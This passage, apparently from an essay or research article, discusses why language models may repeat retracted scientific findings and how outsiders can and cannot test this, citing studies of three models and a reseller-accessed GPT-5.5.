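An outsider who can't see a model's training data can explain its failure to flag a retraction in several ways. The notice may have been missing from the data, the model may have been trained on the notice without learning from it, or it may have learned about the retraction without connecting it to the article's title. Thelwall and colleagues consider the first explanation unlikely because the notices are public, but a public page can still be missing from a particular collection. The agreement among the three models in their study suggests that they learned from similar texts. The models may also have reacted to the same suspicious topics, which would produce some agreement even if none of them had learned about a particular retraction.

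A model that repeats a retracted finding may have learned it from the retracted article, a news story or a later study that supports the finding. The answer might still have warrant only in the last case, and a reader can't tell from the wording which case applies.

Commercial services are also harder to test because outsiders may not know what is in the model's input. Phan and Nguyen used GPT-5.5 through a reseller and found that it gave the current date in all seven checks, although they hadn't supplied it. Providers can also change a model without changing its name, so a later test may give different results for reasons unrelated to the source.

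If a model's training data is public, a researcher could search it for a retraction notice and count how many pages repeat the retracted finding without mentioning the retraction. But finding the notice wouldn't show whether it had affected the model's answer.
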